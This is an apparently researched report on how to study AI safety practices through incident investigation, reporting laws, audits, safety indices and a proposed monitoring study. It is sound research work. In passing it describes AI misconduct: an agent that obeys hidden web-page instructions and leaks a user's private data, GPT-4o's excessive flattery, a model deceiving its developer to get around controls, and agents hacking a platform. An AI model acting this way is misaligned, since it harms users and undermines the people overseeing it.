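*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes investigating incidents involving AI agents much as air accidents are investigated. Suppose a web page contains hidden instructions, and an agent that reads it sends the user's private data to a stranger. The agent misunderstood whose instructions to follow, which is a cognitive error in the paper's framework. A contextual factor (the malicious page) and a system factor (software that failed to screen what the agent read) contributed to that error. Each suggests a different remedy. For instance, the developer can improve the screening, and a deployer can block sites known to carry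 such instructions.

To check these explanations, an investigator needs the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system or access to it, and details of the tools the agent was using. Even a developer with all of this may struggle to find the cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company suggested that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, might have combined to cause the problem.

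AI investigators have a large advantage over air crash investigators. With good logs and the same version of the model, a developer can often repeat an agent's task, whereas nobody can repeat Flight 514 with a warning device on board. Suppose the agent leaks data in 60 of 200 repeats with the malicious page, in none of 200 without it, and in 4 of 200 with the page and a new filter. This experiment gives the developer good evidence, without comparing companies, that the page caused the leak and that the filter stops most leaks of this kind.

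Evidence that a fix works goes out of date faster in AI than in aviation. Terrain doesn't change in response to an aircraft's terrain warning system, but attackers can rewrite a web page until it gets past a filter. Fixes for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, should last longer, though the next model may fail in a new way. The developer therefore has to repeat the test with new attacks and new models, then check whether leaks become rarer in actual use.

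### What the law requires AI companies to report

Three laws require AI incidents to be reported, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares their definitions. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems the Act classes as high-risk. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies the article from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone much of what the Act requires for these systems.

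| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Article 73 (EU) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Developers of frontier models | Large frontier developers | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What they report | "Critical safety incidents" | The same, by California's definition | "Serious incidents" |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
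| Near misses | One narrow kind | The same | None |

California's definition of a reportable incident mostly requires actual harm. It includes one narrow kind of near miss, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause on theft of a model's weights applies only if the theft results in death or injury, although other developers could learn a great deal from a theft that hasn't yet hurt anyone.

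These laws should help governments learn of some grave events quickly, but they will produce few reports that show how to prevent the next one. Article 73 would not cover an AI equivalent of the United crew's near miss in 1974, because nobody was harmed. Under the clause on deception, a developer will report an event only if it recognises that the event was dangerous, which is the weakness Madsen and colleagues found in airlines. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

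### What a report would need for comparisons

Sidhu and colleagues also propose a reporting template, with sensible questions about when an incident began, what the system did and what might have caused the incident. The template would be more useful for investigating incidents than for comparing companies, because a comparison requires four pieces of information and the template includes direct questions about only two of them.

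| Information | What it is for | In the template? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure | Turning a count into a rate | No |
| Model version | Repeating the failure, and seeing whether an update changed anything | Yes, compulsory |
| Safeguards in force | Telling a safeguard that failed from one that was missing or switched off | Yes, optional |
| How somebody detected the incident | Telling more incidents from better detection | No, only the date |

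Suppose a company reports 40 incidents one year and 70 the next, with the same exposure. If incidents reported by users fell from 30 to 28 while those found by automatic monitoring rose from 10 to 42, better monitoring probably explains the increase. Both sources matter in practice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

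The template covers how many people an incident affected, but exposure also includes all the use in which nothing went wrong. Companies would have to report exposure separately, every month or quarter, including periods with no incidents, and break it down by model version and safeguard. Suppose that 90 of 100 reported incidents happened with a certain filter switched on, and that the filter was on for 900 million sessions and off for 20 million. The rates are then 0.1 incidents per million sessions with the filter and 0.5 without it, although the incident counts alone would make the filter look useless.

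Companies would also need a common rule for counting incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether to count a failure as one incident or many when it recurs, or when it harms many people through separate deployments of one model. If one developer files a single report for a flaw that affected 500 customers and another files 500 reports for a similar flaw, their rates will differ by a factor of 500 even if the reports are otherwise correct.

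## Which comparisons of AI organisations could support a causal claim?

Even with better incident reports, a researcher would have to decide whether to compare the ten or so companies that build the leading AI models, the thousands of organisations that deploy them, the dozens of models released each year, or the billions of chat sessions people hold. The best choice depends on where the practice varies. A whistleblowing channel covers a whole company, so a researcher can only compare that company with others or with its own past. A filter for harmful answers can be on for one user and off for another, so a researcher can compare users within a single company.

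| Unit | How many | Example of a question it suits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | About ten | What does each company do, and did a very large change follow? |
| Deployers | Thousands | Does live monitoring reduce harm to customers? |
| Model releases | Dozens a year | Do models with a certain kind of safety training do better on the same test? |
| Users or sessions | Millions or more | Does a new filter reduce harmful answers? |

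Switching to a smaller unit doesn't create more evidence about a practice that belongs to the whole company. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has reports on 78 model releases. But models from the same developer share staff, data and methods, so they tend to do well or badly together. For a company-wide practice, the number of independent releases that would be equally informative is roughly

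effective number = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where N is the number of releases, m is the number per developer, and ρ is the correlation between releases from the same developer. If the 78 releases came from 13 developers with six each, and ρ were 0.5, they would be worth 78 ÷ 3.5, or about 22. If ρ were 1, they would be worth 13.

### Random rollout inside one company

A developer can find out whether a new filter works by switching it on for a random half of its accounts. The developer should randomise accounts, not sessions, because a user blocked in one session may try again in another. Reviewers who don't know which accounts have the filter then read a random sample of sessions from each half. The filter's log can't be used to measure the outcome, because only half the accounts have one.

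This would estimate the filter's effect on this company's users with its current model. If the company doesn't want to leave anyone unprotected, it can test the new filter against the old one, or give it to accounts in random order. Rolling it out country by country would provide weaker evidence, because five countries give only five starting dates, as in the Norwegian checklist trial, however many people live there.

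Abusers can spoil the comparison by moving between accounts. Suppose abusers in each half would get 1,000 harmful answers a month without the filter, and the filter blocks 600 of those in its half. If abusers then get 300 of the 600 through unfiltered accounts, there will be 400 harmful answers in the filtered half and 1,300 in the other. The filter will appear to cut harmful answers by 69 per cent, but giving it to everyone would cut them by 60 per cent. Assigning accounts that share a device or payment card to the same half would help, but the company cannot find out how many abusers went to a rival's model.

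The company also controls what it publishes. If it runs ten of these trials and reports only the two with good results, outsiders will think its safeguards work better than they do. Registering each trial with an outside body before it starts would let outsiders see that the other eight went unreported.

### Deployers that adopt at different dates

For practices that involve a whole organisation, comparisons of deployers are the most promising, partly because deployers adopt practices at different times. A difference-in-differences analysis would estimate a practice's effect on the deployers that adopted it. The usual sources of bias are that deployers adopted the practice after an unlucky year, when incidents would probably have fallen anyway, or that the practice changed how many of their incidents they found.

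Staggered dates add a less obvious danger. Bank A starts live monitoring in 2027 and Bank B in 2028. Staff get better at using the alerts, so A's incidents per million sessions fall by 2 in the first year and by another 3 in the second. B's fall by 2 in its first year. A researcher who uses A as the comparison for B in 2028 gets

−2 − (−3) = +1

so monitoring appears to cause incidents, although it helped both banks. A common form of regression makes comparisons like this automatically and mixes them with sound ones. The solution is to compare each new adopter only with deployers that haven't adopted yet.

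Deployers are also not fully independent of one another. Trout and colleagues report that three model providers account for over 80 per cent of deployments, so an update from one of them can change the incident rate at thousands of deployers on the same day. If most of the banks with monitoring use that provider, the effect of the update will look like an effect of monitoring. Researchers can remove it by comparing deployers with and without monitoring that use the same provider's model in the same month, as long as the update affects both groups equally.

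### Audit duties and the missing comparison group

A legal duty seems promising because companies don't choose whether it applies to them. Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires independent audits.

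A comparison of state laws won't help much, though, because the leading developers offer the same models in all three states. If an audit in Illinois makes a model safer, users in New York benefit too. The remaining option is to compare developers before and after 2028. The audit duty starts on the same day for all developers that already qualify, so none of them can show what would have happened without it. Developers that qualify later will start at different times, but they will probably qualify because they have grown, so their first audit will coincide with a jump in exposure.

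According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), auditors will examine whether the developer complies with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. A company could therefore pass despite having many incidents. A study of these audits should first test whether they change what companies do, before testing whether incidents fall.

AI companies also face outside scrutiny before 2028. Reuters' *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, early access to a model in 2025. A study that uses 2027 as the "before" period would measure what the Illinois audits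 add to this scrutiny, which could be very little even if auditing works well.

The six companies' agreement is a poor natural experiment. It is voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies also promised to form internal safety teams and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the same date. A month later they are due to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. If incidents fell in 2027, nobody could tell which of these measures was responsible.

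Microsoft and Amazon attended the accord's launch but didn't sign, according to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026). With only these two companies to compare with six signatories, chance alone would give both non-signatories the worst records one time in 28. Both companies also chose not to sign, and they sell access to models from companies that did.

Comparing different kinds of incident within the six companies would be more informative. Reuters reports that the planned controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. If they work, incidents of that kind should become rarer once the controls are running, while wrong answers about medicines, for example, shouldn't change much. The case for terrain warnings in aircraft used the same reasoning. The comparison could still mislead if something else made companies worry about intrusions in particular, and there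 has been such an event. In September 2026, *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) described public alarm after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Auditors could create a better comparison by randomising the order of their audits. If each of the six companies had ten controls to audit, its auditor could randomly choose five to examine first. After six months, researchers could run the same tests on the 30 audited controls and the 30 still waiting. This would show whether an audit improves the control it examines, but it would miss any benefit from companies fixing all ten because they knew an auditor was coming.

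### The $500 million line in New York

New York's RAISE Act divides developers at a revenue threshold, which suggests a regression discontinuity. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Those whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year have extra duties. The text of the Act, as published by the New York State Senate, treats the two groups as follows:

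| | $500 million or less | More than $500 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Face the Act's fines for failing to report an incident | No | Yes |

A regression discontinuity would need many developers just above and just below the $500 million revenue threshold, but few companies with revenue near that amount are likely to train such expensive models. The Act also counts the revenue of affiliates, so a small AI lab that belongs to a very large company is far above the threshold.

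With so few companies, the answer depends on how the researcher fills the gap. Here are four invented developers, of which the two largest have the extra duties:

| Revenue | Incidents per million sessions |
| --- | --- |
| $100 million | 9 |
| $300 million | 6 |
| $2 billion | 4 |
| $10 billion | 3.2 |

One researcher compares the two companies closest to the $500 million threshold and gets 4 − 6 = −2, so the duties seem to prevent two incidents per million sessions. Another draws a straight line through the two points on each side and extends both lines to the threshold. They reach 3 from below and 4.15 from above, so the duties seem to cause about one incident per million sessions. A third does the same with revenue on a logarithmic scale, gets 4.6 from below and 4.7 from above, and finds practically no effect. All three methods are defensible. They would nearly agree if there were many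 companies between $450 million and $550 million, because nobody would have to extend a line far. OSHA's injury lists could support this kind of study because they contained thousands of workplaces.

Even with more companies to compare, reported incidents could jump at the threshold without any change in safety, because only developers above it risk a fine for failing to report an incident. The reports are also exempt from public disclosure, and from 2028 the state will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them, so an outside researcher couldn't tell which companies had the incidents.

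California's threshold is in the same place, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so any jump there would reflect both laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the New York law does not apply to companies that only use or build on other developers' models. A threshold for deployers would be far more useful to researchers. If a rule applied to deployers with more than 250 employees, for instance, there could be enough companies on either side of the threshold to compare.

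### The same test for every model

Researchers can avoid the problems of incident reporting by testing every model in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, which covered 56 models at its launch on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own, which checks whether users can get around a model's refusals. It gives more weight to how often a model refuses harmful requests, but also counts how often it answers harmless ones, since otherwise a model that refused everything would come top.

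A combined score can hide a practice's effects. If a weighted average counted refusals of harmful requests twice as much as answers to harmless ones, a model that refused 90 per cent of harmful requests and answered 60 per cent of harmless ones would score 80. A model that refused 75 per cent and answered 90 per cent would also score 80. A stricter filter could move a model from the second result to the first without changing its score, so researchers should analyse the two rates separately.

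The index also doesn't test the same layers of protection for every model. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their makers' own services, which may include filters around the model. It runs open-weight models itself, without separate safety classifiers. This approach makes sense for measuring what a motivated person could get from each model, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the classifiers out. It is less suitable for judging developers' practices, because a company's score won't reflect a good classifier it builds to go with its open-weight model.

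Above all, these scores measure models, so two companies with the same score may have very different security, whistleblowing channels and incident response, which a refusal test can't detect. A deployer may also add its own safeguards or give the model access to tools that make a failure more harmful. The first version of the index leaves out bias, manipulation and privacy, where the right response depends more on judgement or context.

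A single score for each model can't show which practice produced it. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* argues that developers should report test results from both before and after they add safeguards. The difference would show what the safeguards achieve together. To separate them, a developer could test one model with every combination, as in these invented refusal rates for harmful requests:

| | No filter | Filter |
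| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 60% | 85% |
| Extra safety training | 80% | 90% |

The extra training adds 20 points without the filter but only 5 with it. Either number would be hard to recover by comparing companies, because one company may have the training, another the filter, and a third both. The developer can test all four combinations in an afternoon, at least for safeguards it can switch on and off.

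Researchers who follow scores over time need the test to stay the same. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its Decision Index, a different ranking, it raised the share built on private datasets from 25 to 45 per cent to guard against gaming. It also dropped a safety test that no longer separated models because so many did well on it. Both changes were sensible, but a rise in scores between the old version and the new one could come from the revision. Running older models through the new version would show how much of the rise did. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, which removes one way for scores to rise without any gain in safety.

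### Spillovers, anticipation and changing models

A good safeguard at one AI company can also protect the customers of others. Suppose a deployer with monitoring spots a new attack and tells its model provider, which blocks the attack for all its customers. Incidents per million sessions fall from 10 to 5 at deployers with monitoring and, entirely because of the shared fix, from 10 to 8 at those without it. The usual comparison subtracts the second fall from the first and gives an effect of 3 incidents, although monitoring prevented 5 at the deployers that had it and 2 at the others. Shared fixes therefore bias the estimate downwards, the opposite of the bias from abusers who move between accounts. To measure the shared benefit, researchers would need to compare whole groups of deployers that don't share fixes with each other, and with only three dominant providers there are very few such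 groups.

Companies also act before a rule takes effect. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the state announced an enforcement team in November, with registration already open, although the law doesn't start until 1 January 2027. The Act states that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. If preparation cut a company's incidents from 10 to 7 a month in late 2026, and the law then cut them to 6, a comparison of December with January would show a drop of only one, a quarter of the total effect. The "before" period should end before companies could reasonably expect the rule, but for safety frameworks that point would be several years and many models ago.

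The models can change more than the practices during a study. Trout and colleagues say that the length of task an AI agent can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months, which is about eightfold growth in a year. Monitoring that works well on short chats in January may miss a harmful step in the middle of a long task in December. Comparing deployers in the same month keeps the comparison fair, but the result may apply only to the models studied. Researchers should report results for each generation of models and repeat the study, instead of pooling several years of data to get one precise average.

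None of these designs can measure an effect on a disaster that hasn't happened. The RAISE Act concerns single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause over a billion dollars of damage. Researchers can test whether a practice blocks a particular step towards such a disaster, but how much this reduces the risk depends on whether the disaster could happen without that step.

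### A protocol for live monitoring

Live monitoring at deployers is a good candidate for a full study because many companies could adopt it and some of the harm it should prevent is common. The study would need a strict definition of monitoring, because a company that buys the software and ignores the alerts may truthfully say that it has monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers, from filters that act during a session to periodic reviews of old logs, and note that people have to sort through large numbers of alerts.

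| Part of the study | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Eligible deployers | Companies whose AI agents can change customers' accounts, with a year of session counts and no live monitoring |
| Practice | Software screens every session as it happens, and a named person reviews alerts within a day |
| Adoption date | The day monitoring goes live, from the software supplier's records |
| Comparison group | Deployers without monitoring on that date, in the same industry, with the same model provider and a similar size and claims history |
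| Main outcome | Claims by harmed customers that an insurer pays, per 100 million sessions |
| Follow-up | 12 months before and 12 months after, with 6 more months for late claims |
| Outcome that monitoring shouldn't affect | Claims for injuries on the company's premises |
| Result that counts against monitoring | The 95 per cent confidence interval rules out a reduction of 15 per cent or more |

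Each comparison deployer gets the same starting date as the adopter it matches, and stays in the comparison group even if it later adopts monitoring. This makes the estimated effect of monitoring somewhat too small, but dropping these companies would be worse. Many of them will have adopted monitoring after an incident, so the comparison group would lose companies that had incidents. An adopter that abandons monitoring stays in the monitored group, and a company that closes counts until the day it closes.

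The outcome excludes claims for the deployer's own losses, because a deployer that monitors its agents would find more of those losses. Customers notice a wrongly emptied account whether or not the company monitors its agents. Insurers would first have to label the claims that involve AI. According to Trout and colleagues, most of the risk from AI agents currently sits in policies that don't mention AI. The labellers shouldn't know which companies have monitoring, and several claims from one flaw at one deployer should count as one.

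A monitored company might also notice mistakes early and compensate customers before they make a claim. That is a real benefit if the customers lose nothing, but it could also keep claims out of the record. As a second check, outside testers could send the same harmless but tricky requests to every deployer's agent each quarter and count the mistakes.

With 200 deployers in each group and an average of 10 million sessions a year at each, the results might look like this:

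| | Year before | Year after | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer claims per 100 million sessions, monitored | 50 | 30 | −40% |
| Customer claims per 100 million sessions, comparison | 50 | 40 | −20% |
| Injury claims per 100 premises, monitored | 20 | 19 | −5% |
| Injury claims per 100 premises, comparison | 20 | 19 | −5% |

Claims fell to 0.6 of their earlier rate at monitored deployers and to 0.8 at the others. Dividing 0.6 by 0.8 gives 0.75, so monitoring prevented an estimated 25 per cent of claims. If claims are independent of each other, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a 14 per cent reduction to a 35 per cent reduction. With a tenth as many sessions, it would run from a 51 per cent reduction to a 16 per cent increase, which is too wide to show whether monitoring reduced claims.

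The injury claims, like the payroll errors in the earlier example, are a check for better management. If they had fallen from 20 to 15 at monitored companies and stayed at 20 elsewhere, better management could account for the whole 25 per cent difference in customer claims. A fall in customer claims that began several months before monitoring went live would also suggest a cause other than monitoring.

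The study must also be able to produce a finding against monitoring. If customer claims had fallen from 50 to 40 in both groups, the interval would run from a reduction of 12 per cent to an increase of 14 per cent. That rules out a 15 per cent reduction, which the researcher set in advance as the smallest worthwhile benefit. The researcher would then have to publish the conclusion that monitoring, as these companies carry it out, isn't effective enough to justify requiring it for this purpose. If the interval includes both a large benefit and no benefit, the result is inconclusive, and the researcher should say so.

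Companies in this study still choose whether to adopt monitoring. A supplier with a waiting list could largely solve this problem by drawing lots. If 400 deployers want monitoring and the supplier can install the software at only 200 this year, it could pick the first 200 at random and leave the rest of the protocol as it is.
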